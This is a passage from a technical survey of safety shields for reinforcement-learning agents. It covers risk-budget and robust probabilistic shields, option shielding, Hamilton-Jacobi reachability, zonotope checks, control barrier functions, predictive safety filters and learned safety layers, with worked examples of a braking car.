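Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the risk of the whole run by adding a budget to the state. The run starts with a budget $p$, the total probability of a violation that the engineer accepts. Whenever the agent acts, it also decides what budget $q(s')$ to carry into each possible next state, subject to

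$$\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,q(s')\le q \quad\text{and}\quad q(s')\ge V(s').$$

The average budget therefore never rises, and each state's budget is at least the lowest risk achievable from that state. A state that violates the constraint has a risk of 1, so its budget must be 1. Since the average budget never exceeds $p$, the probability of ending up in such a state cannot exceed $p$ either.

Suppose the car with unreliable brakes is at $v=2$, $g=3$ with a budget of 0.05. Holding speed would need 0.19, so the car must brake. The brakes fail one time in ten, and reserving 0.19 for that case uses up 0.019 of the budget. If the brakes work, the car arrives at $v=1$, $g=2$ with a budget of up to $0.031/0.9$, or about 0.034. It can then hold its speed once, at a risk of 0.01, but not twice, because the risk at $v=1$, $g=0$ is 0.1.

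Value iteration, the usual method for computing $V$, approaches it from below, so stopping early underestimates the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a variant that also computes an upper bound. They tested the budget on tasks with between 81 and more than 100,000 states and risk limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The agents stayed within the limit during and after training. Two standard algorithms for cumulative constraints also appeared to learn the limit, but failed to optimise the reward in any of the tasks. The safety constraint slowed learning considerably where the direct route was dangerous, because the agents had to find a detour.

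With this method, an agent has to learn how to use its budget. Heck and colleagues offer shields for agents that don't take a budget into account. Their shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the actions the agent tried to take in each situation, and allows another action only if the worst policy this would permit still meets the overall limit. The order in which actions are added matters, because useless risks added early can leave too little room under the limit for valuable ones.

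The list can also grow during operation, but only between episodes. In the earlier example, two states are equally likely, each has a fatal action, and the failure limit is 0.5. A shield that updated its list within an episode would approve the fatal action in whichever state occurred, because the other state's fatal action would not be on the list. Either addition alone would meet the limit, but the agent would be certain to fail.

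In the power-management task, this online shield kept failures at the required 1 per cent and allowed 79 per cent of the agent's choices, compared with 77.1 per cent for a classical shield. The gain was much greater in a drone-delivery task with a failure limit of 20 per cent, where the classical shield allowed 20.7 per cent of choices and a shield built from logs allowed 65.6 per cent while just meeting the limit. The online shield handled at least 700 decisions a second on a single processor core, fast enough for a vehicle that needs ten or twenty a second.

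### When the probabilities are uncertain

All these calculations assume that the transition probabilities are known. They are usually estimated from data, and a small error can invalidate the limit. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with a confidence interval and requires the budget condition to hold for the worst probabilities inside the intervals.

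If the car's brakes failed 100 times in 1,000 trials, for example, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 8.2 to 12.0 per cent. The shield would use the upper end, and the risk of braking at $v=2$, $g=3$ would rise from 2.0 to 2.9 per cent. A model with many uncertain probabilities needs wider intervals, because the guarantee holds only if every interval contains its true probability.

No finite set of trials can show that a transition is impossible, so the method also needs either a complete list of the possible transitions or an assumed minimum probability for each of them.

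With a confidence of, say, 95 per cent, the intervals contain the true probabilities. If they do, every policy the shield allows stays within the risk limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield allows a policy close to the best safe one, and that the difference shrinks as the data grow. When the shield works on an abstraction, this second result holds only if the abstract history determines exactly what happened in the full system.

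In their experiments, shields that treated estimated probabilities as exact often broke the limit when samples were few. The robust shields stayed within it but earned less reward until they had more data. In one version of the game Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no valid shield existed. The measured safety rates come from only 15 episodes per evaluation, averaged over three training runs. That is a weak check on a small failure probability, so the safety claim rests mainly on the proof. The team also sampled every action in every state from a simulator, which would be impossible with a car on a road. A guarantee learned from a simulator covers the real car only as far as the simulator is accurate.

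### Shielding actions that last several steps

Some agents choose among options, which are courses of action that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. Checking only the first step can miss a danger in a later one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives each option a safety score, the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps. An option of ten steps that are each safe with probability 0.99 scores about 0.90.

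Calculating an option's safety score exactly would require a model of the environment, so a neural network estimates it instead. After each step, training moves the estimate towards the safety of that step, multiplied by the estimated safety of the rest of the option if the option continues. The engineer writes a logic program that defines the safety of a single step.

The test of option shielding used a simulated city in which the agent repeated its previous move with probability 0.3, as if it had inertia. Such an agent may be unable to stop if it waits until a pedestrian is in the next cell. Option shielding reduced violations by 98 per cent with a pretrained network and by 75 per cent with a network that learned during the task, compared with a shield that checked single steps. The single-step shield did badly because it checked only whether the next cell was occupied, not whether the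 agent could recover from the next state.

These reductions come without a hard guarantee of safety. The method multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by that option's safety score, then rescales the results. If the agent has two equally likely options with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, it still picks the dangerous one a tenth of the time. The tests also assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, and the agent had four fixed options.

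### Keeping the number of states manageable

Each quantity added to a finite model multiplies the number of states. If every quantity is divided into 100 intervals, a model of one car following another needs a million cells to cover both speeds and the gap. A third car adds another speed and another gap, which brings the total to ten billion cells. Even at one byte per cell, the table would take 10 gigabytes. A rule with memory enlarges the table further, because each cell needs a separate entry for every state of the rule's automaton. Tempest stores each state individually, and Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that this restricts it to small models.

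The simplest remedy is to leave out of the model everything that doesn't affect safety. In the Pacman test of the risk budget, the shield's model included the agent and the ghost but not the coins, each of which would have doubled the number of states.

Merging states that do affect safety is riskier. A merged cell is safe only if one action works for every state in it, and the errors build up from step to step. Storing the example car's gap in blocks of four shrinks the model from 100 states to 25, but the smallest gaps counted as safe at speeds 2, 3 and 4 grow from 1, 3 and 6 to 4, 8 and 12. A coarse enough grid may leave no safe cells. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a point that circles an obstacle. Every real path outside the obstacle is safe, but on a grid with cells one unit wide the elimination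 removes every cell.

Their remedy is to choose coordinates that fit the motion. In polar coordinates, the circling point keeps a constant radius, so its path follows a row of cells and never enters the obstacle. To find where a cell can lead, the computer converts the cell to the original coordinates, applies the dynamics and converts the result back. The resulting shield is valid in both coordinate systems.

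For the example car, a suitable coordinate is the spare room $m=g-v(v-1)/2$. Braking leaves $m$ unchanged, so blocks of four still identify the recoverable states exactly. However, the shield blocks some safe actions, such as holding speed at $v=2$, $g=3$, because other states in the same block have less room.

In 2024, Brorholt and colleagues shrank the grid by changing its coordinates. For a bouncing ball that a controller must keep in motion, they replaced the ball's height with its mechanical energy, which stays constant in free flight. This reduced the grid from 520,000 cells to 650 and the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. For a satellite avoiding obstacles, polar coordinates reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300. Converting the ball's new table into a decision tree compressed it further, to 49 nodes, which would suit a small onboard computer.

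A good coordinate usually comes from knowing the physics. No such quantity was available for a pole balanced on a cart, so a curve was fitted to the result of three elimination passes on a coarse grid. The software finds the successors of a cell by sampling points in it. This is much faster than a rigorous calculation, which took 41 hours for the original ball model, but it can miss a dangerous transition. A safety guarantee therefore needs the rigorous calculation or a proof that the samples cover every case. Methods that check continuous states directly don't need a grid.

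A shield can also avoid computing the full table by examining only the states that the system could reach soon. Heck and colleagues describe online shields that check a fixed number of steps ahead from the current state and block actions based on the result. Memory use then depends on the length of the lookahead, but the computation must finish before the next decision is due.

The lookahead must be long enough to reveal every unavoidable violation. For the example car, the proposed action plus three further steps are enough, because the elimination finished after three passes. With only two further steps, the shield would let a car at $v=4$, $g=9$ hold its speed. The car would then be at $v=4$, $g=5$ and would hit the wall three steps later even with full braking. A shorter lookahead is safe only if the shield also requires the planned path to end in a state already known to be recoverable,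 such as a standstill.

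## Checking actions in continuous systems

A car's speed and a robot's joint angles vary continuously, so a table can store them only approximately. When a model is available, engineers mostly use one of four methods to decide whether a continuous action is safe: Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, zonotope checks, control barrier functions or predictive safety filters. All four aim to ensure that every next state the model allows is recoverable. They describe the recoverable states differently, so they need different amounts of computation before the system runs and at each step.

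### A car and a fixed obstacle

The car in the earlier example drives straight at a fixed obstacle, brakes at up to 8 m/s² and receives a new acceleration $a$ from its agent every 0.1 seconds. At speed $v$, its state is recoverable if the gap $d$ to the obstacle is at least the stopping distance, $v^2/(2\cdot 8)=v^2/16$, which is 25 metres at 20 metres per second.

The shield has to apply this condition to the state after the action:

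$$d' = d-0.1v-0.005a,\qquad v' = v+0.1a.$$

Requiring $d' \ge v'^2/16$ at $v=20$ gives

$$0.255a+0.000625a^2\le d-27.$$

| Gap | Right-hand side | Largest safe acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 3 | 11.4 m/s², more than most cars can deliver |
| 27.2 m | 0.2 | 0.78 m/s² |
| 27 m | 0 | 0 (hold speed) |
| 26 m | −1 | −3.96 m/s², about half the braking power |
| 25 m | −2 | −8 m/s² (full braking) |

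Below 25 metres no action is safe. The car goes from 27 to 25 metres in a single step, so a shield that applies this limit exactly may let the agent hold its speed at one decision and require full braking at the next.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

For this car, a line of algebra gives the recoverable states. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds them numerically for systems where algebra fails. It computes a value function $V(x)$, the smallest margin to failure that remains if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance $w$ as badly as possible. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, use the standard equation

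$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{a}\min_{w}\,\nabla V\cdot f(x,a,w)=0,\qquad V(0,x)=\ell(x),$$

where $f$ gives the rate of change of the state and $\ell$ is the signed distance to the forbidden set. The solver works through it on a grid:

1. Set $V=\ell$ at every grid point. For the car, $\ell=d$.
2. Step backwards in time, updating $V$ with the equation.
3. Keep the smaller of the old and new values at each point, because a state from which failure is unavoidable within one second is also lost over two.
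4. Stop at the chosen horizon, or when $V$ no longer changes.

The car's value function converges to $V=d-v^2/16$, the gap left after full braking. Its gradient is $(1,\,-v/8)$ and the state changes at the rate $(-v,\,a)$, so $V$ changes at the rate given by their dot product, $-v-va/8$. Full braking gives the maximum rate, which is zero, so further steps leave $V$ unchanged.

The shield then looks up $V$ at the predicted next states and allows the action if no value is negative. If the model and its disturbance bounds hold, this method yields the largest safe set, so it blocks the fewest actions. A solution computed over a finite horizon guarantees safety only for that long. For the car at 20 metres per second, a horizon of 2.5 seconds is enough because the car has stopped by then.

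Computing time and memory are the main obstacles, because the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as the table of a finite model does. Weekly and Bayen wrote a solver for graphics processors and timed it on a workstation card. A pursuit problem with three state variables and 51 points per axis took 8.9 milliseconds. A problem with four variables took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis and 222 milliseconds with 51. Going from 31 to 51 points multiplied the number of cells by 7.3 and the time by 13.5, partly because finer cells also need shorter time steps. With six variables and 51 points per axis, a single copy of $V$ in 32-bit numbers would take 70 gigabytes, more than three times the card's memory.

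These times allow a robot with three or four state variables to recompute its safe set while it moves. With more variables, the safe set still has to be computed offline. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at about five or six variables, with seconds to minutes of computing even for small problems. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026), however, reports more than 115 hours and 2.4 gigabytes for a small test vehicle, even on a coarsened grid. Neural networks can approximate $V$ in much higher dimensions, up to 80 in the benchmarks of *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng and Sahin, 2026), but a separate proof must then cover the network's error.

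Grid solutions contain errors too. In four dimensions, Weekly and Bayen's unsafe set was 7.1 to 7.5 per cent smaller than an established solver's. Nearly all of the difference came from how much the scheme smooths the solution and how it extends the solution past the edge of the grid. When the two solvers matched in both respects, their sets agreed to within 0.6 per cent. An unsafe set that is too small lets dangerous actions through, so a shield that uses a grid solution needs a margin at least as large as the numerical error.

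### Reachable sets and zonotopes

Using sets with a simple shape removes the need for a grid. The engineer computes one control-invariant set in advance. At each step, the shield computes the reachable set of the proposed action, meaning all states the system could occupy after the step under any disturbance in the model. If the invariant set contains the reachable set, the action is safe.

A common shape for the reachable set is the zonotope. It has a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ whose columns, the generators, are directions in which the state may deviate. The zonotope contains every point $c+G\beta$ whose coefficients $\beta_i$ lie between −1 and 1. If flat sides bound the invariant set, so that it consists of the states $s$ with $Cs\le q$, Krasowski and colleagues use the test

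$$Cc+|CG|\mathbf{1}\le q.$$

Suppose the car's actual acceleration may differ from the commanded one by up to 0.5 m/s². The invariant set must then be based on only 7.5 m/s² of braking. One valid set has a separate flat side for each 1 m/s interval of speed, and the side for speeds between 20 and 21 m/s is $2.8v-d\le 28$. The car is $d=30.2$ m from the obstacle and moving at $v=20$ m/s, and the agent proposes to hold that speed.

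| Symbol | Meaning | Value for this side |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ | One row per side of the invariant set, giving the direction it faces | $(-1,\ 2.8)$ |
| $q$ | How far the set extends in each of those directions | 28 |
| $c$ | The expected next state: gap and speed | $(28.2,\ 20)$ |
| $G$ | How far each unknown can shift that state | $(-0.0025,\ 0.05)$ |
| $\lvert CG\rvert$ | How far each unknown can shift it towards the side, whatever its sign | 0.1425 |
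| $\mathbf{1}$ | A column of ones, which adds up the unknowns | 1 |

The left-hand side is $27.8+0.1425=27.94$, so the action satisfies this inequality, and it satisfies the others too. Accelerating at 1 m/s² gives 28.23 and fails. Because the set has flat sides, it requires a gap of 28 metres at 20 metres per second, although braking at 7.5 m/s² takes only 26.7. More and narrower sides would reduce the difference.

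When the reachable set is a zonotope and the set that must contain it has flat sides, the test is exact, meaning it passes if and only if the reachable set fits inside. The guarantee also requires that disturbances are bounded and that the computed reachable set includes every state the system could reach. Software can move a zonotope forward by one step with matrix multiplications if the system is linear, but for a nonlinear system it must also enlarge the set to cover the linearisation error. In their planar quadrotor benchmark with six state variables, Krasowski and colleagues linearised the dynamics about hover and assumed that the disturbance stays constant between decisions.

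Computing reachable sets takes time polynomial in the number of state variables for most set representations. The matrix $C$, which describes the flat sides of the invariant set, is harder to compute. Scalable methods also represent the invariant set as a zonotope, and computing its sides quickly becomes infeasible as the number of dimensions and generators grows. A zonotope with 50 generators in ten dimensions can have about five billion sides.

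Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, avoid the conversion by comparing the two zonotopes directly. Let the reachable set have centre $c_1$ and generators $B_1$, and the invariant set $c_2$ and $B_2$. The shield looks for a matrix $\Gamma$ and a vector $\omega$ with

$$B_1=B_2\Gamma,\qquad c_2-c_1=B_2\omega,\qquad \|[\Gamma\ \ \omega]\|_\infty\le 1.$$

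The equations express the reachable set in terms of the invariant set's generators, and the inequality limits each of those generators to its full length. With 50 generators in the invariant set and ten in the reachable set, the shield has to find 550 numbers that satisfy linear constraints, which is a routine problem. A solution proves that the reachable set lies inside the invariant set. For some reachable sets that do lie inside, the constraints have no solution, so the shield may reject a safe action.

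This representation has let engineers handle larger linear systems. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) computed an invariant set for a chain of five pendulums, with ten state variables and five inputs, in about one second. A classical method that works with flat sides had not finished after 24 hours. In *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes*, Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano (2024) computed a related set for a system with 100 state variables in under 15 seconds. This set contains the states from which the system can reach a target within 20 steps. *Robust MPC for Large-scale Linear Systems* (2025) nevertheless describes robust invariant sets as almost always intractable for systems with five or more state variables. The zonotope results suggest that much of this difficulty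 comes from how software stores the sets.

None of these timings is for a strongly nonlinear robot. For nonlinear systems, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved boundaries. It keeps the control input as a variable inside the reachable set, so one computation finds the inputs that avoid the obstacles. It also checks every time interval up to the horizon, so it detects collisions that would happen between decisions. The check needs no invariant set, but the guarantee ends at the horizon unless the last reachable set lies in a region already known to be safe.

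### Control barrier functions

Both methods so far let the system run up to the boundary and then intervene hard. A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. It is a function $h(x)$ that is non-negative on the safe set, and the shield limits how fast it may fall:

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. On the boundary, where $h=0$, the condition becomes $\dot h\ge0$, so the state cannot cross it. Further inside, $h$ may fall, but only at a limited rate. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) gives the standard result that a system starting in the safe set stays there if every state has an input that satisfies the condition and the controller always picks such an input.

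Most work assumes dynamics of the form $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, in which the input $u$ enters linearly. The condition is then linear in $u$, and the shield can find the closest safe action with a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly:

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12\|u-u_{\text{agent}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha(h(x)).$$

For the car, the Hamilton-Jacobi value function $h=d-v^2/16$ also works as a barrier. With $\alpha(h)=\kappa h$, the condition becomes $-v-va/8\ge-\kappa h$, or

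$$a\le-8+\frac{8\kappa h}{v}.$$

The quadratic program then has an obvious solution, which is the smaller of the agent's acceleration and this bound.

| Gap at 20 m/s | Exact one-step limit | Barrier, $\kappa=10$ | Barrier, $\kappa=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m | none within the car's power | none within the car's power | 0 |
| 27.2 m | 0.78 | 0.8 | −6.24 |
| 26 m | −3.96 | −4 | −7.2 |
| 25 m | −8 | −8 | −8 |

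With $\kappa=2$ per second, the car has to start slowing at 35 metres, and the braking builds up smoothly. With $\kappa=10$, the barrier behaves almost like the exact check. A larger $\kappa$ therefore gives the agent more freedom but makes the ride less comfortable. Either value keeps the car safe if the controller acts continuously.

This car decides only ten times a second, however. At 27.2 metres, the barrier with $\kappa=10$ allows 0.8 m/s², slightly more than the exact limit. After one such step the gap is 4 millimetres shorter than the car needs to stop. The error is tiny here, but it grows with the length of the step. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give a version for sampled systems, which requires

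$$h(x_{k+1})-h(x_k)\ge-\alpha(h(x_k)),\qquad \alpha(r)\le r.$$

With $\alpha(r)=r$, this is the exact check. The condition is generally no longer linear in the action, and for some nonlinear systems the optimisation becomes nonconvex, so a solver may miss the best solution or find none.

The hard part is finding a valid $h$. The plain distance $h=d$ fails because its derivative, $-v$, does not contain the acceleration, so the condition places no limit on the agent's choice. The derivative of a two-second following rule, $h=d-2v$, does contain the acceleration, but at a distance of 40 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, the condition requires braking at 10 m/s², which is harder than the car can brake. The quadratic program then has no solution, even though the car needs only 25 metres to stop. This barrier is valid only at speeds up to 16 metres per second.

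Engineers have no general method for constructing a barrier function $h$ for complicated systems. Krasowski and colleagues note that the effort can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and Guerrier and colleagues add that designers do not know in advance how large a safe set is possible. Engineers can learn $h$ from data, but this weakens the guarantee. Once $h$ is available, the computation needed during operation depends mainly on the number of inputs and constraints.

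For linear systems, Wabersich and colleagues construct the barrier from an invariant set. They scale the set around the origin by a factor $\gamma(x)$ so that it just contains the current state, and define the barrier as $h=1-\gamma(x)$, which falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the original set's boundary. If the engineer designs the set with enough margin for disturbances, the filter also brings the system back after it strays slightly outside, which a plain containment check cannot do.

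Each decision for the pendulum chain took 3.4 milliseconds on average. For a real electric motor with two state variables, solving the quadratic program in advance for all cases produced 127 regions, each with a simple formula. The slowest possible evaluation took 28 microseconds, well within the motor's 150-microsecond cycle.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter needs no description of the whole recoverable set. At each step it searches for a plan that starts with the agent's action, or one as close to it as possible, and ends in a small terminal set $S_f$ where a simple controller can keep the system safe for good. If such a plan exists, the next state is recoverable, because the plan shows how to recover from it. After a version for linear systems, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, extended the idea to nonlinear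 ones. With a perfect model, the filter solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_0-u_{\text{agent}}\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i\in X,\;\; u_i\in U,\;\; x_N\in S_f,$$

where $X$ and $U$ contain the permitted states and inputs, and $x_0$ is the current state. The filter then proceeds as follows:

1. If the search finds a plan of $N$ steps, execute its first action and store the rest.
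2. If it finds none, plan with one step fewer than last time. The unused part of the last valid plan always solves this shorter problem, so the filter can fall back on it.
3. If the stored plan runs out, the system has reached the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over.

If the agent leads the car into a state where the search for a new plan fails, the car follows the plan that was valid one step earlier. Safety therefore does not depend on finding a new plan at every step.

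For the car, the terminal set is a standstill in front of the obstacle. Full braking reduces speed by 0.8 metres per second in each step, so a car at 20 metres per second needs 25 steps to stop, plus up to two more if the filter first lets it accelerate slightly. With a horizon of 27 steps, the filter reproduces the exact limits to within about 0.04 m/s², always erring on the cautious side. With a horizon of 20 steps, braking could reduce speed by at most 16 metres per second, so the filter would find no plan at this speed, even on an empty road. Too short a horizon makes this filter overcautious but not unsafe, because every plan must end in the terminal set.

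Real models are wrong, and errors accumulate along the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the constraints more at each later step, to leave room for corrections. At step $i$ they shrink each limit by the fraction

$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the reserve and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly a feedback controller removes a deviation. In their pendulum test, with $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\rho=0.99$, the limits at the end of a 20-step plan were 38 per cent tighter than the real ones. With the same values, a plan of 58 steps would have no room left at all. A longer horizon thus helps only if the model is good enough.

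Their main theorem is that if the filter finds a plan at the start and the model error stays small enough with a given probability, the system satisfies its constraints at all future steps with at least that probability. The theorem proves that a small enough error bound exists but doesn't give its value, so they chose the test settings by random simulation. In the 2018 test, a simulated pendulum had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. With the filter, the policy learned this in eight episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, with no violations, while the same policy without the filter broke the limits.

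A disturbance larger than the model allows can push the system into a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem that always has a solution, because it penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them. This steers the system back to states where the ordinary filter works, but the system may violate constraints on the way.

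The main drawback is the online computation. For a linear system, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, write the filter as a quadratic program with one variable for each input at each planned step. The number of constraints is the horizon times the number of limits per step, plus the number of constraints that define the terminal set. The car's filter has 27 variables and 109 constraints, so it is easy to solve. For nonlinear systems, the problem is usually nonconvex, and the time needed to solve it is hard to predict.

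Recently reported computation times suit slow robots and cars better than motor control. Wabersich and colleagues (2025) tested a steering filter that combined an 80-step plan with a barrier condition, using a linear model with six state variables and a car driving at 30 kilometres per hour. Each decision took 5.95 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond cycle. Planning under disturbances takes more computation, and how well it scales again depends on how sets are represented. In *Zonotope-Based Elastic Tube Model Predictive Control* (2025), planners based on zonotopes handled chains of masses and springs with up to 20 state variables, whereas those based on flat-sided sets failed at about three masses or more.

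Schoellig and colleagues describe model predictive shielding, a variant that needs less computation because it skips the optimisation. It simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed backup policy and allows the action if the simulated run stays safe. Fixing the backup has no disadvantage for the car, since full braking is the best backup. In other systems, the method is as cautious as any other with a single fallback.

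### When the obstacle moves

Suppose the obstacle is another vehicle approaching at 5 metres per second. The gap shrinks by $v+5$ metres every second, so full braking gives $\dot h=-5$ for the barrier $h=d-v^2/16$. The condition requires $\dot h \ge 0$ on the boundary, and no action achieves this. The function $h$, which was a valid barrier for a fixed obstacle, is therefore not valid for an approaching one.

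A larger gap helps only in part. The car needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second, during which the other vehicle covers 12.5 metres, so the designer could use

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{16}-\frac{5v}{8}$$

and require 37.5 metres. Full braking then keeps $h$ constant until the car stops. After that, the other vehicle keeps coming and $h$ falls below zero. For the same reason, a standstill is no longer a valid terminal set for a predictive filter. The designer has to settle for passive safety, assume that the other driver brakes, or find a terminal region that others cannot enter.

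If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of the car, $h$ drops to −5 at once. The invariance proof does not cover this jump, because it assumes that $h$ changes only through the modelled dynamics. A shield can prepare for it only by treating hidden areas as possibly occupied. When there are several obstacles, barriers that are each valid alone can conflict, as traffic rules can.

Krasowski and colleagues point out that predictive filters do not easily accommodate moving obstacles or people. A Hamilton-Jacobi solution can include an obstacle's motion in the state. The three-variable problem that Weekly and Bayen solved in 8.9 milliseconds does this for two vehicles, using their relative position and heading and treating the other vehicle's steering as the disturbance. Each additional vehicle would add more variables. Reachable sets handle motion more directly, since the shield can compute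 the region each obstacle might occupy in each time interval and check that the robot's reachable set does not overlap any of these regions. The shield still has to account for what happens after the last interval.

### Choosing among the four

| Method | Work before operation | Work at each step | Guarantee if the model holds | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Solve for $V$ on a grid | Look up $V$ | Largest possible safe set, up to grid error | Exponentially with state variables; about four to six in practice |
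| Zonotope check | Compute an invariant set | Compute a reachable set and test whether it fits | System stays in the invariant set under all bounded disturbances | Polynomially for most reachable sets; conversion to flat sides fails early |
| Control barrier function | Find $h$ and prove it valid | Solve a small quadratic program | System stays where $h\ge0$, with a separate condition for sampled control | Little at each step; finding $h$ can be exponential |
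| Predictive safety filter | Choose a terminal set and bound the model error | Optimise a plan of $N$ steps | Constraints hold from any start with a valid plan | With horizon, inputs and constraints; hard to predict for nonlinear models |

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the sensible choice for systems with up to about four state variables, especially when disturbances are strong and a smaller safe set would block too many actions. For a larger system, an engineer can solve a simplified version and use the result to estimate how much of the safe set another method excludes.

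A control barrier function is a strong choice when someone can derive a valid barrier $h$ from the physics, as for the car, because it takes little compute, is smooth and is easy to tune. It is a poor choice when the only argument for $h$ is that it looks reasonable, because a reasonable-looking barrier can be invalid, as the two-second rule was.

Zonotope checks suit systems with more state variables, nearly linear dynamics and a fixed safe region. Wabersich and colleagues recommend zonotopes for roughly 10 to 50 variables. An arm with seven joints is within this range, with 14 variables counting positions and velocities. But its dynamics are strongly nonlinear, so the timings for linear systems do not apply to it.

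A predictive filter makes sense when the designer knows a safe resting state but cannot describe the set of states from which the system can reach it. The filter needs a fast computer and a horizon long enough to reach the resting state. The methods also work well together. A Hamilton-Jacobi value function can serve as a barrier, and an invariant set computed with zonotopes can serve as the terminal set of a predictive filter, which shortens the plan.

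For any method, the slowest decision matters more than the average one. The pendulum filter takes 3.4 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 milliseconds, but this average doesn't limit how long a single step can take. The motor's 28 microseconds is an upper limit. A shield without an upper limit needs a stored safe action, such as the next step of the last valid plan, to execute when the computation runs late.

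## Learning the safety check from data

The four methods for continuous systems all start from a model with bounded errors, but for some machines nobody has one. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) reports a test on a soft robotic limb, whose bending is hard to capture in equations. A walking robot on loose ground is similarly hard to model. In such cases, engineers can record transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state, and fit a function that predicts which actions are safe. They lose the proof of safety, because the induction behind a shield needs a check that never passes an unsafe action, and a fitted function may pass one in any state.

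### Correcting actions with a learned linear model

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, introduced one of the simplest designs. They start from a safety signal $c$, a measured quantity that must stay below a limit $C$, such as a temperature or the closeness to a wall. A small neural network reads the state and outputs a vector $g(s)$ with one number for each component of the action. Each number predicts how much the signal changes per unit of that component:

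$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^\top a.$$

Here $g$ is a vector of sensitivities, whereas in earlier sections it was the constraint function. Dalal and colleagues fit the network to recorded transitions by minimising the squared prediction error. The prediction can be a complicated function of the state, but it is linear in the action, so a short calculation gives the correction.

Let $a_0$ be the proposed action. If its predicted signal is within the limit, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the closest acceptable action lies on the boundary, where the prediction equals $C$. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the correction must point along $-g$, and the new action has the form $a_0-\lambda g$. Putting this into the prediction gives $c+g^\top a_0-\lambda\,g^\top g=C$. Solving for $\lambda$, and using zero when no correction is necessary, gives

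$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{c+g^\top a_0-C}{g^\top g}\right),\qquad a^*=a_0-\lambda g.$$

Suppose $g=(0.3,-0.4)$, the agent proposes $(1,-1)$, the signal is at 0.5 and the limit is 0.9. The predicted signal is $0.5+0.3+0.4=1.2$, which is 0.3 above the limit. Since $g^\top g=0.25$, the multiplier is $0.3/0.25=1.2$. The layer executes $(1,-1)-1.2\,(0.3,-0.4)=(0.64,-0.52)$, which lowers the predicted signal to 0.9.

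The 2018 tests used four simulated tasks. In two, the agent set the velocity of a ball, in one or three dimensions, to follow a target inside a box. In the other two, it controlled the thrust of a spaceship in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. For each task, the team recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions, fitted the network, and then trained agents with 10 random seeds. No agent with the safety layer violated a constraint. Agents penalized near the walls instead kept violating constraints at all six penalty margins tested. In the spaceship tasks, only agents with the layer learned to reach the target.

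The count of zero violations includes the training runs but not the pretraining. The pretraining data came from episodes of random actions that ended if the object crossed the boundary, so collecting it could cause violations. Dalal and colleagues assume that on real equipment a conservative backup controller would take over at that point.

### Why zero violations did not settle the matter

The linear model predicts only one step ahead. For the example car, a check on the next gap would come far too late, because full braking changes that gap by only 4 centimetres. The model also has no term for motion that continues when the action is zero, so if the car holds its speed ($a=0$), the model predicts an unchanged gap. That holds for the ball, which stays put when its commanded velocity is zero, but not for a spaceship, which drifts. Dalal and colleagues compensated by starting corrections 0.05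 units from the walls of a corridor 1 unit wide. They expect their method to work where an adjustment over one or a few steps is enough to avoid a violation. A car would need a much larger margin, and calculating that margin requires a model of the brakes.

The fit is also approximate. Least squares makes the typical error small, but a safety proof needs a bound on the largest error in the dangerous direction. When the sensitivities are close to zero, the formula divides by a tiny number and may produce an action that the motors cannot deliver.

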